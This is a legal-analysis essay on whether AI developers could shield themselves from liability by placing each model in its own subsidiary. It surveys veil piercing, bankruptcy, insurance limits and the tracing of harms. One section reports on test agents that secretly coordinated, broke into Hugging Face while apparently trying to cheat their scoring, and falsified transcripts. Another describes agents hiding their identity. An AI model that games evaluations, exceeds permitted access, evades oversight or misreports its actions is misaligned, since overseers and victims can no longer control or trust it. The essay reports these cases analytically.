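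In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), Zambian villagers who blamed a copper mine for polluting their water sued both the mining company and its British-based parent, Vedanta. According to UKSC Blog's *Case Comment*, the Supreme Court said that owning a subsidiary merely gives a parent the opportunity to control its operations, and that a duty of care depends on how far the parent uses that opportunity, whether by managing the operations, supervising them or just giving advice.

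Two years later the UK Supreme Court considered claims by Nigerian communities over oil spills from pipelines run by a Shell subsidiary (*Okpabi v Royal Dutch Shell*). The villagers' lawyers had set out four ways in which a parent might owe a duty of care. It might take over or share the management of the activity, give defective advice or issue defective policies, take active steps to make its subsidiaries follow group safety policies, or publicly claim to supervise a subsidiary more closely than it does. ESCR-Net's *Okpabi and others (Appellants) v. Royal Dutch Shell Plc and another (Respondents)* reports that the court found an arguable case on shared management and on enforcing group policies. The court also said that the four were only examples and that ordinary negligence principles apply.

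Both rulings decided only that the claims could go ahead, and Vedanta settled without admitting liability. But the reasoning fits AI developers unusually well, because most of the leading ones publish a safety policy that sets out how they will test all their frontier models and when they will withhold one. If the parent writes that policy and its staff carry it out, victims could argue that it took responsibility for each model's safety. Perversely, a parent could reduce its risk of liability by saying and doing less about safety.

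In November 2025 the High Court in London went further and held the mining group BHP liable for a dam collapse in Brazil, in a claim brought by more than 600,000 people. BHP and another mining company, Vale, jointly owned the dam's operator. The judge applied Brazilian law, which makes polluters strictly liable, and found that BHP counted as a polluter because it controlled the operator, according to Linklaters' *English High Court rules in claimants favour in Brazilian dam liability judgment*. Macfarlanes' *BHP liable in landmark 36bn claim over Mariana dam mining disaster* leaves open whether English law would have given the same result.

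### Recovering money the subsidiary paid out

If victims cannot sue the parent directly, they may be able to recover money the subsidiary paid to the parent. Most American states let creditors undo a payment that a company made to hinder, delay or defraud them. Creditors can also undo some payments without proving that intent, if the company got less than reasonably equivalent value in return and was left insolvent or with too little capital for its business. The usual time limit is four years. In bankruptcy, a trustee can bring these claims for all the creditors.

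Take the model company that brings in $3 billion a year and pays the parent $1.9 billion in royalties and staff fees. If a fair price for the licence and the staff were $900 million a year, the company would overpay by $1.5 billion over eighteen months. If the victims got all of that back, they would have $2 billion with the cash and insurance, or 10% of the judgment.

The fair price of a licence would be hard to prove, because nobody else sells one for that model. The group's tax records might help, since tax authorities generally expect related companies to charge each other what unrelated companies would pay. If the parent had justified a low royalty to the tax authorities, it would have trouble defending a high one in a bankruptcy court.

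Creditors have sometimes recovered very large sums under these rules. The energy company Kerr-McGee moved its oil and gas business into a new company and left decades of environmental debts with its chemicals business, Tronox, which it spun off in 2006. Tronox went bankrupt three years later. In 2013 a judge found that the transfers had been fraudulent, and Anadarko, which had bought Kerr-McGee, settled for $5.15 billion. In that case, however, the valuable business had once belonged to the company with the debts. If a model's company had only ever held a licence to the weights, its creditors could not claim that someone had taken the weights away from it.

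### The next model's company and the old one's debts

Victims might instead pursue the company that holds the developer's next model. A company that buys another's assets does not ordinarily take on its debts unless it agreed to, the sale was really a merger or a fraud, or the buyer is a "mere continuation" of the seller. To find a continuation, courts usually look for common ownership and a transfer of assets from the old company to the new one.

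The new model's company would have the same owner as the old one. But if the parent trained the new model itself and licensed it directly to the new company, the old company would have transferred nothing. The victims' case would be stronger if the new model was an updated version of the old weights, or if customers' contracts moved to the new company automatically on launch day.

California and a few other states also have a "product line" rule for injuries from defective products. In *Ray v. Alad* (1977), the court let a man who had fallen from a ladder sue the company that had bought the ladder maker's business and kept making the same ladders under the same name. A developer that sells each new model under the same brand looks a little like that buyer. But the rule normally requires that the takeover left the victim with no one else to sue, and it is unclear whether a court would call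 two generations of a model the same product.

Either way, victims would usually reach only another thinly funded company. If the new company also had $200 million in cash, that would cover another 1% of the judgment.

### When the model's company has closed

A developer that retires a model may also dissolve the company set up for it. In Delaware, a dissolved corporation can still be sued for three years. Before it pays its owners, it must set aside money for known claims and for claims that it has reason to think are likely to arise, in some cases over the following ten years. If it sets aside too little, creditors may be able to recover money from the owners, but only up to the amount the owners received when it dissolved. A parent that had already taken most of the money out as royalties would have little to return.

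Insurance can allow victims to pursue a company long after it has dissolved. In 2013 Delaware's supreme court allowed asbestos victims to seek a receiver for Krafft-Murphy, a company dissolved more than a decade earlier, because it still had insurance policies that might pay them. A policy that covered only claims made during its term would not help AI victims who claimed after it ended.

### Bankruptcy and the talc cases

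The parent might also try to use the subsidiary's bankruptcy to end the claims against itself. Johnson & Johnson tried this three times with claims that its talcum powder had caused cancer. In October 2021 it used a Texas law to split its consumer business into two new companies. One got the products and nearly everything else. The other, LTL Management, got the talc claims and filed for bankruptcy two days later.

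To defend the split against accusations of fraud, Johnson & Johnson had promised to fund LTL's talc debts up to the value of the consumer business, about $61.5 billion. In January 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that a company with that much support was not in financial distress and could not stay in bankruptcy. LTL filed again that April, within hours of the dismissal taking effect, and a judge dismissed the second case in July. A third subsidiary, Red River Talc, proposed a settlement of roughly $9 billion in a Houston bankruptcy court. The judge rejected it in March 2025 because of problems with the claimants' vote and because it released too many other parties from liability. Johnson & Johnson then said it would return to fighting the claims in the ordinary courts.

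A model subsidiary without a guarantee would avoid the problem that defeated LTL, because a $20 billion judgment would make it insolvent. But the bankruptcy court generally could not release the parent from victims' claims without their consent unless the parent was bankrupt too. The Supreme Court set that limit in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), which stopped a settlement that would have protected the Sackler family, the owners of the opioid maker Purdue. Congress has made an exception for asbestos, which Johnson & Johnson hoped to use because many claimants said its talc contained asbestos, but it has made none for AI.

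Bankruptcy could still help the parent in two ways. Judges sometimes pause lawsuits against a parent while its subsidiary reorganises, and the pause can last for years. Georgia-Pacific's asbestos subsidiary, Bestwall, filed in 2017 and was still in bankruptcy eight years later. The bankrupt subsidiary may also control some of the victims' best claims, because courts often treat veil piercing and the recovery of money paid to the parent as claims that belong to all the creditors together. The subsidiary's managers, whom the parent appointed, could then propose to settle those claims cheaply, although a judge would have to approve the settlement and creditors could object. A claim that the parent was itself negligent normally stays with the victims.

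### Whom AI plaintiffs have sued

People suing AI companies have so far relied mainly on what each defendant did. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. Google did not own Character Technologies, but the founders had worked on similar technology at Google, which later paid to license the company's models and rehired both of them.

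In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of the case proceed. She treated Character.AI as a product for claims about its design, and let Garcia argue that Google was liable for making a component of it and for aiding Character Technologies' wrongdoing. The component claim rested on the allegation that Google had helped to build its own model into the product. A parent that trains a model and supplies it to its subsidiary would be more closely involved than Google allegedly was. But Conway decided only that the claims could proceed, and no court decided whether they were true. Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, on undisclosed terms.

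Plaintiffs suing OpenAI have tended to name several companies in the group. When the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued over his suicide in August 2025, they named the nonprofit at the top (OpenAI, Inc.), two companies below it (OpenAI OpCo and OpenAI Holdings) and the chief executive, Sam Altman. They also listed employees and investors to be identified later. A suit that December over a man who had killed his mother and himself also named Microsoft, a major shareholder. Plaintiffs can easily name an extra defendant at the start, and the defendants must then explain which of them did what.

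Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight other states followed in October, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). California sued on 16 November over a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and the Los Angeles Times reported that the state blames inadequate safeguards at OpenAI. Such a claim concerns the developer's own conduct, so it would not depend on piercing the corporate veil even if a separate company had held the model.

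Four days earlier, a group of nonprofits had asked a San Francisco court to stop five developers from building more advanced models. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* names Meta Platforms and Anthropic, PBC, the parent companies of their groups. It also names both OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation. It names Google but not its parent, Alphabet, and two companies called SpaceX Super Intelligence but not SpaceX itself. The plaintiffs evidently thought that SpaceX still had separate AI companies in November 2026.

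The nonprofits want a court order rather than damages, so how much money each defendant has matters less to them. They need an order that binds whoever trains the models. Placing finished models in separate companies would not prevent that, as long as the parent still trained them.

### Laws that look beyond one company

A few statutes already make it harder for a business to escape duties by splitting itself up. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million the year before. Affiliates include any company that controls the developer, any company it controls, and any company with the same owner. A group with $10 billion in revenue therefore could not avoid these duties by training its models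 in a new company with no sales.

California's SB 53 determines which companies must follow its rules, but it does not make one affiliate pay another's debts. It also gives victims no new right to damages, though the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Because the law applies to whoever trained the model, a subsidiary that only deployed it might have no duties under the law, while a parent that trained it might still have them.

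Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the provider were a subsidiary with €3 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €90 million based on its own turnover, but €3 billion based on the turnover of a group with €100 billion. In competition and data protection cases, EU courts have calculated the maximum from the turnover of the whole economic unit, including the parent. The AI Act's rule on general-purpose models refers only to the provider's turnover, so a developer could argue that the smaller figure applies. No court has settled the point, and the fines go to public budgets rather than to victims.

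Victims may gain more from the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defects. A manufacturer can be the company that develops a product or the one that sells it under its own name, and the maker of a defective component can be liable too. So if the parent trained the model and the subsidiary sold it, an injured person could probably claim the full amount from either. If both were outside the EU, the person could claim from an importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.

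Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability also does not shrink because someone else's act contributed to the harm, which could matter when criminals misuse a model. But only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damaged property or lost data. If a defect in a model caused a hospital's computers to shut down, a patient injured during the shutdown could claim, but the hospital could not recover its own costs under the directive.

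## How large could the harm be beside one company's assets?

If an AI model did $300 million of damage, the subsidiary in the earlier illustration could cover it with cash and insurance, and the victims would have no reason to pursue the parent. Limited liability starts to matter when the harm passes $500 million. Nobody knows how often that would happen, but relative to the company's assets, the worst AI harms could be far larger than the losses that lenders to single-purpose companies usually plan for.

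### A burning building and a faulty model

The harm that a ship or a model does to strangers can exceed the asset's value. The indictment of the *Dali*'s managers alleges an economic loss of at least $5 billion, more than a hundred times the ship's value after the crash, according to the Justice Department's *Foreign Operators and Technical Superintendent of M/V Dali Indicted*. Unlike a ship, a model could do harm in many places at once, because its developer can run as many copies as it has computers for. The cost of training the model doesn't limit the damage those copies could do.

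Most physical accidents also stay in one place, as when the bridge collapse closed one port, but malicious software can spread around the world in hours. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released the NotPetya malware through Ukrainian accounting software, and it soon crippled the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House later put the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) imagine a similar case in which researchers testing a model at an AI developer ask it to write a computer worm, and the worm escapes the test environment and reaches millions of machines. Victims in many countries would find it harder to sue, and those who won would have to share the same $500 million.

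Insurers worry most about losses that happen at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 buildings, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 million fire each year. In an average year it pays for ten fires, or $100 million. If the fires are independent, more than twenty will happen in a year only about once in 600 years, so $200 million is nearly always enough to cover a year's claims.

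Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses that all use the same AI model, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing $10 million. If those losses could come only from one flaw in the model, the insurer would pay an average of $100 million a year, but it would pay nothing in 999 years out of a thousand and $100 billion in the other one.

Real cases fall between these extremes, because businesses use a model for different things and add their own safeguards. The closest precedent may be the security update from the software company CrowdStrike that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers on 19 July 2024. Parametrix, a company that insures against such outages, estimated that the crash cost Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of that. An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can correct every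 copy at once, which should shorten an episode like this, but it can't correct copies that others run from published or stolen weights.

Because every copy of the model would have the same flaw, the subsidiary's creditors would also have no undamaged copy to sell, and only the parent could retrain the model. The *Dali*, by contrast, kept much of its value because a buyer could repair it, and a fleet owner would still have had its other ships.

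### How much insurers could pay

The largest insurance policies for property damage and liability, such as those for airlines and nuclear plants, cover up to a few billion dollars each. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that a company could combine several of them to get at most about $20 billion in coverage. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, so the estimate is unlikely to understate what insurers can do.

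American property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of assets over liabilities of about $1.1 trillion. They could not spend it all on one disaster, because it also backs all their other policies on houses, cars and businesses. Trout roughly estimates, from the premiums insurers collect, that the total cover under those policies is $30 trillion to $45 trillion.

A large policy may not cover the harm that happens. Trout expects existing insurance to pay for most of the small AI accidents seen so far, such as a chatbot inventing a company policy, but is nearly certain that this insurance excludes warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. If hackers working for a government used a model to cut off a city's electricity, an insurer could cite two of those exclusions. Merck's insurers refused to pay for damage from the NotPetya cyberattack,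 arguing that it was an act of war. A New Jersey appeals court ruled against them in 2023, but by then many insurers were rewriting the exclusion to include cyberattacks by states.

Policies also usually limit what they pay for any one mistake. In one of Trout's examples, a technology company insured for up to $5 million per claim has a data breach that leads to 50 lawsuits. The insurer treats the breach as a single claim and pays $5 million in total.

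Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in its stock market filing, which said that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so one shouldn't read too much into any single risk. Risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to Ortutay's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). But this warning is consistent with Trout's figures.

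Owners often underinsure even ordinary property. Maryland insured the Key Bridge for $350 million, which the insurer paid in full, Insurance Journal reported. That was 7% to 8% of the expected cost of a new bridge.

### Could the whole group pay?

Trout also asked whether each leading developer could pay a sudden $20 billion judgment, and found it extremely unlikely that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon would be unable to. Each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not pay. It was uncertain whether Anthropic and OpenAI could, because they would have had to raise the money from investors just after a disaster.

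Those figures date from mid-2025, when Trout put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. A $20 billion judgment would have taken about 15% of the $131 billion Anthropic had on hand before the offering, so the company would now probably pass Trout's test.

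A company's stock market value is a poor measure of what victims could collect, because it reflects future profits that a disaster may wipe out. BP's share price roughly halved in the ten weeks after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill began in 2010. The spill cost BP more than $65 billion, which it paid over many years from asset sales and later profits. An AI developer may have less to sell. Trout points out that the start-ups' assets are mostly intangible or consist of skilled staff, who can leave for a competitor because California does not enforce non-compete agreements.

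BP's case also shows why it matters which company owes the money. A subsidiary, BP Exploration & Production, held the lease on the well, and the BP group's parent company guaranteed its payments under the main settlement with the government. Without that guarantee, or a court ruling against the parent, claimants would have depended on the subsidiary's own assets.

Trout's reassuring finding about the largest developers also rests on the assets of whole groups. If Alphabet put a model in a subsidiary with $500 million, victims could get money from Alphabet's hundreds of billions only if Alphabet chose to pay or a court made it pay. Trout overlooks this distinction when discussing xAI, which seemed safer than other start-ups partly because its backer, Elon Musk, was then worth about $374 billion. But Musk was not liable for xAI's debts, so victims could not have counted on his money.

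Trout chose $20 billion as an amount insurers could plausibly cover, not as an estimate of the harm a model might do. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, the law student Friedman (2025) argues that no single developer could pay for a sufficiently bad catastrophe. Friedman's reference points are Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage, and the Covid-19 pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Even at only $1 million per death, the damages would be $1 trillion, almost as much as the surplus of American property and casualty insurers.

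In 2015, Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge published a scenario in which a cyberattack blacks out fifteen American states and Washington, DC. They estimated that the blackout would cost the US economy $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most severe version. The table compares these losses with the illustrative subsidiary's cash and insurance and with the money Anthropic had on hand before its offering, assuming that all of that money could go to victims.

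| Loss | Estimated cost | Share that $500 million would cover | Share that $131 billion would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike update, Fortune 500 companies only | $5.4 billion | 9% | All |
| NotPetya | $10 billion | 5% | All |
| Hurricane Katrina | $125 billion | 0.4% | All |
| Blackout scenario | $243 billion to $1 trillion | 0.05% to 0.2% | 13% to 54% |
| Covid-19, United States only | $16 trillion | 0.003% | 0.8% |

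These examples show how large losses of each kind can get, but they are not estimates of what AI will do, and AI caused none of the real events. They also suggest that Trout disagrees with Friedman and Weil less than it first appears. The richest developers could pay for a very bad cyberattack and perhaps for a disaster on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, but none could pay for a pandemic.

The single-model subsidiary therefore matters most for disasters whose losses the group could have afforded to cover. For a group worth $500 billion, it determines who bears 97.5% of a $20 billion loss. For a $16 trillion loss, it would determine who bears about 3%, because victims would have to bear the rest even if they took everything the group owned. That 3% is still about $500 billion, which would matter a great deal to the victims who received it.

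### Losses that courts do not compensate

Victims often cannot recover purely economic losses, meaning lost income or extra costs that do not result from an injury to them or damage to their property. In American maritime law, this rule comes from *Robins Dry Dock*, the 1927 decision that ended most of the remaining claims over the *Dali*. A dry dock had carelessly damaged a ship's propeller, which kept the ship out of service for another two weeks. The company chartering the ship sued for its lost profits but could not recover them because it did not own the propeller.

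The city of Baltimore's claims under this rule included police overtime, road repairs on the diversion routes and lost taxes (Monnox, *Dali*). According to The Maritime Executive, the judge dismissed those claims and one by the shipping company Star Bulk, whose vessels could not reach their loading berth. By the time the trial was due in June 2026, virtually all the unsettled claims were of this kind. *After Multiple Settlements, Judge Delays Civil Trial Over Baltimore Bridge Collapse* (Kunzelman, 2026) described them as losses alleged by businesses and local governments.

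Courts often follow a similar rule in cases on land. In 2019 California's supreme court rejected claims by businesses that lost customers when a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes for months. In 1972, after a contractor cut the power cable to a factory, the English Court of Appeal allowed the factory to recover the value of the metal spoiled in its furnace and the profit on that metal, but not the profit on four more batches it could have made during the outage. French law has no general bar on such claims.

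Judges defend the rule by arguing that one accident can disrupt so many people's business that liability would have no natural end. Monnox quotes a further argument, that unlimited claims could stretch liability insurance "to the breaking point". In one exception, a court let commercial fishermen recover lost income after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill because they depended so directly on the sea. Congress wrote a broader version of that exception into the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 but has passed nothing comparable for AI.

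Under this rule, much of the harm from a large cyberattack would go uncompensated. If criminals used a model to cause a blackout, injured patients and companies whose generators burned out could claim damages, but a shop that closed for a week probably could not. Courts are less settled on whether files locked by ransomware count as damaged property. The rule would also exclude much of the $16 trillion estimate for Covid-19, since the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers, who made it in 2020, attributed nearly half of it to lost output. So a disaster that led to the $20 billion judgment against the illustrative subsidiary could have done far more harm than that.

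None of this depends on how a developer arranges its companies, because a parent that held the model directly would escape the same claims. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit liability simply because it would be "enormous" or "indeterminate", and that harms such as election interference may not fit any tort claim.

### When no court could collect

Anthropic's filing also warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Weil observes that nobody would be left to sue over human extinction, and that a lesser catastrophe might still stop the courts from working. In such cases, dividing the developer into separate companies would make no difference to victims.

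Weil therefore proposes that courts act before a catastrophe happens. If a model did modest harm in a way that suggested it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the developer had taken. If there were ten such near misses for every catastrophe, each award would have to equal roughly a tenth of the catastrophe's cost to make the developer pay for the whole risk. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, that is $100 billion per near miss. Anthropic could have paid one such award from the money it had in October 2026, but a subsidiary with $500 million could have paid only 0.5% of it.

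## Could a harm be traced to one model's company?

When the ship *Dali* hit the Key Bridge, its name was on its hull and its owner's name was in a public register, so claimants knew whom to sue before anyone knew why the ship had lost power. Investigators took about a month to trace the power loss to a loose wire, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB* (2025). The ship's owner and manager sued the builder, Hyundai, over what they called a "fatally flawed" ship. Law360's *Shipbuilder Must Face Bridge Wreck Suit In US, 3rd Circ. Told* reports that a judge dismissed that case and that they have appealed. Maryland could settle with the owner without waiting for the outcome, and leave the owner to pursue the builder.

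A hospital hit by a cyberattack can see that someone has locked its files, but it may not know that an AI model helped, let alone which one. If each model had its own company, the hospital would need to identify the model before it could name the right company.

### The parties behind an attack

Suppose a developer trains a model and a security firm modifies it to look for weaknesses in computer networks. An IT company then deploys the modified model as an agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision. A criminal signs up as a customer and uses the agent to attack a hospital. During the attack, the agent gets help from another agent run by a different company.

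To win a negligence claim, the hospital would have to prove something different about each of these parties.

| Party | What the hospital would have to prove, besides a duty of care | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | It tested or protected the model carelessly, and better work would have prevented the attack | The security firm's changes removed the protections |
| Security firm | A careful firm would not have made these changes, and the attack depended on them | The original model could already do this |
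| IT company | It failed to check customers or watch for misuse, and would otherwise have stopped the criminal | The developer had said the model was safe |
| Company running the other agent | It carelessly let its agent help, and the attack would have failed without that help | The request looked innocent |

The claim against the criminal is the easiest to prove, since the attack was deliberate, but the hospital may never find the criminal or recover any money.

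Proving that the carelessness caused the harm is often the hardest part. If the developer skipped a month of safety tests, the hospital would have to show that the tests would probably have exposed the problem, that the developer would then have fixed the model or held it back, and that the criminal would have failed without the model. If a rival's model could have done the same job, the hospital may be unable to prove the last point.

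A claim for a defective product can avoid some of this, because the hospital would have to prove a defect but might not have to prove carelessness. It would still have to connect the defect to the attack. American courts haven't settled whether AI models are products.

Whether a harm can be traced to one company's model depends largely on who kept records. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log what each customer does with it, but it usually has no such logs once it publishes a model's weights. Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that this gives developers a perverse reason to publish the weights of a dangerous model, since victims will find it harder to show that a criminal used it. Under a negligence rule, a jury could at least treat the decision to publish as careless. Strict liability would not counter this incentive, because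 the developer's care would be irrelevant and the missing evidence would still protect the developer.

### Which AI acted?

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes an imaginary case set in 2030. A phone app running Anthropic's Claude offers to speed up someone's home internet, and the person taps "Yes". Claude makes seventeen copies of itself. Some of them consult a service built on OpenAI's GPT-7, while a group of small agents based on Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, examines the router and nearby networks. Amazon's Alexa coordinates with them, and twenty minutes later the job is done.

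Three months later, two FBI agents knock at the door. The home network has been using the neighbours' connections, including a defence contractor's, and that may be a crime. An agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" had approved one of the routes, but nobody can work out whose agent it was. The Qwen agents, which no longer exist, had also consulted MeshBoost, a network-mapping service that says its AIs only pass on data from users.

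Arbel and colleagues propose companies run by AI agents as a solution to two identification problems. "Thin" identification means connecting each AI action to the person or company behind it. "Thick" identification means sorting AIs into separate agents with stable goals of their own, so that the law could penalise the agents themselves. A victim who wants money from a developer mainly needs thin identification.

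They give six reasons why it is hard to say which AI acted. Agents work in swarms, and models from different companies work together. An agent can change bit by bit until nothing of the original remains. Many agents exist only for minutes, copies may share part of the original's memory, and nobody can reliably read an agent's goals from its weights.

Only some of these difficulties would matter for single-model subsidiaries. The seventeen copies of Claude would not be a problem, because the same subsidiary would hold the model whichever copy was at fault. Mixed teams would be a problem, since a different company could hold each member's model. Updates would also be a problem if version 6.1 belonged to one subsidiary and version 6.2 to another. Short-lived agents would matter mainly if nobody had kept logs.

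The confusion may also be deliberate. Arbel and colleagues note that people who use or make AI agents risk liability, so they will generally want their agents to be hard to trace. They compare this to hiding behind layers of subsidiaries, except that starting another agent is vastly easier than forming another company. The mysterious build in their example might not have been Claude, since any agent can give a false name.

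### The break-in at Hugging Face

A real case in July 2026 raised several of these problems at once. OpenAI was testing how well agents running several of its models could hack, with fewer safeguards than it applies to its products. The agents were supposed to work separately. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how their test was automatically scored so that they could cheat.

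Even OpenAI took days to discover that its own agents were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Porcaro (2026), citing press reports in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, writes that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then.

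At least two models took part. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote that an unreleased internal model was the main one and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. That figure would be a poor guide to dividing the damages, because OpenAI reported that agents using GPT-5.6 Sol had copied some private data from Hugging Face to a public page. Their share of that harm could be much larger than 5%.

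If OpenAI had put each released model in its own company, the internal model, which did most of the damage, would probably have had no company, because OpenAI never meant to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol would have had one, but that company would not have been running the test. OpenAI, the parent company, chose the safeguards, ran the computers and was supposed to keep the agents apart, so Hugging Face could have sued OpenAI for its own negligence.

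Hugging Face would probably have had to prove carelessness, though. Negligence law covers a model that a developer uses only internally, but Ramakrishnan argues that product liability does not, because nobody has sold or distributed the model.

A developer could try to limit its liability for harms during testing by creating the subsidiary earlier and having it run the tests. But the parent could still be liable if the subsidiary used the parent's servers and agents escaped because the parent had secured those servers badly. The July agents communicated through a service that OpenAI hosted for all of them. If two subsidiaries shared such a service, each could blame the other's model or the parent.

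Outside testers make it even harder to trace a harm to one company. OpenAI also disclosed separate incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of tests run by two outside partners and reached the public internet. Someone harmed by such a test might have to sue the tester for how it set up the test, the developer for lowering the model's safeguards, or both.

METR's investigation also shows how much of the evidence a developer controls. Three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days and received about 1,300 agent transcripts. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR said, however, that OpenAI had been very forthcoming and had removed nothing else important without the report saying so. The data was missing some activity, and there was too much data for the investigators to read without relying heavily on AI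 agents, which were often unreliable. The July agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated.

A court can make a company hand over more than METR received, but not records that nobody kept. Soon after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate or review the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

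### How separate companies could make it harder

Suppose a developer sells three models, and the hospital can prove only that the criminal used one of them. If a single company sold all three, the hospital could sue that company without proving which model the criminal used. If a separate subsidiary sold each model, each subsidiary could deny that its model was involved, and under the ordinary rules of proof the hospital could lose against all of them. The hospital might still have a claim against the parent company if the parent had trained all three models carelessly.

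Even if the hospital identified the model, the subsidiary could say that the parent had trained it badly, while the parent could say that the subsidiary had failed to monitor its customers. Both could blame the deployer. Each argument might be partly true, and the hospital would have to pay lawyers and experts to answer all of them.

Contracts can also move the cost to deployers. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) says that frontier developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms, which can do little to test or fix the model. The institute campaigns for stricter AI laws, and the paper's summary gives no examples. But indemnities, which are promises to cover another company's legal losses, are common in software contracts.

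An indemnity does not bind the hospital, which can still sue the developer. It lets the developer recover the money from the deployer afterwards, if the deployer can pay. If the deployer had promised to indemnify a single-model subsidiary, that promise could be an asset that victims might reach, depending on its wording. A promise to the parent instead would protect the parent without adding to what the subsidiary could pay.

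The parent would probably hold most of the evidence, including the training records, the early test results and perhaps the usage logs. In American lawsuits, each party must hand over relevant documents that it possesses or controls, and a subsidiary can argue that it doesn't control its parent's files. Courts often reject that argument if the subsidiary can easily get the files, and a claimant can also demand them directly from the parent. Separate companies would therefore be more likely to delay access to the evidence than to prevent it. But a judge may dismiss a claim before the parties have to share evidence if the claimant cannot plausibly say what each defendant did wrong.

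### A register of models and agents

Separate companies could also help claimants. A subsidiary with only one model would have a registered name and an address for legal papers, so a claimant who knew which model was involved could find a company to sue. The subsidiary's customer contracts would all concern that model, which might make it easier to trace the deployer and the user.

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes a more direct way to make AI traceable, with one register for frontier models and another for AI agents. The United States has registers for cars, pesticides and medical devices, but none specifically for AI.

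Before deploying a frontier model, a developer would have to tell the government the model's size, its training data, how it was tested and its known risks. Businesses that bought access would have to check that the model was registered, much as employers must check that a new worker is allowed to work. The government could quickly stop most commercial use of a dangerous model by suspending its registration. The disclosures would be confidential, so they would help regulators more than victims, at least until a lawsuit was under way.

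The register of agents would be public. If a legislature made users or developers liable for what their agents did, each agent would have to be linked to a person or company that others could sue. Hadfield is mainly concerned with contracts and markets, but such a register could also help injured strangers. In the router story, the FBI could have looked up build 3847.20b if the agent had given its real name.

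Hadfield expects people to enforce registration by refusing to deal with unregistered agents. That could work for an agent used to buy goods or open a bank account, but it would work less well for one used to break into a hospital's computers, because the hospital never agrees to deal with it. Criminals could run unregistered agents from published weights.

Neither register would require a separate company for each model. A haulage firm registers every lorry, but someone hit by one of them can still claim against all of the firm's assets. A register of models could likewise show victims whom to sue without reducing what they could collect. Hadfield also says that if the law ever let people sue AI agents directly, the agents would need assets or insurance to pay claims. A single-model subsidiary would need them too, since knowing its name is of limited use to victims if it has only $500 million.

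### When nobody can prove who caused the harm

Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules of proof for victims who could not tell which defendant had harmed them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit his eye. California's supreme court held both liable unless one could prove that his shot wasn't the one. The rule could help a hospital that knew a criminal had used one of two models, but normally only if both companies had been careless and the hospital had sued both.

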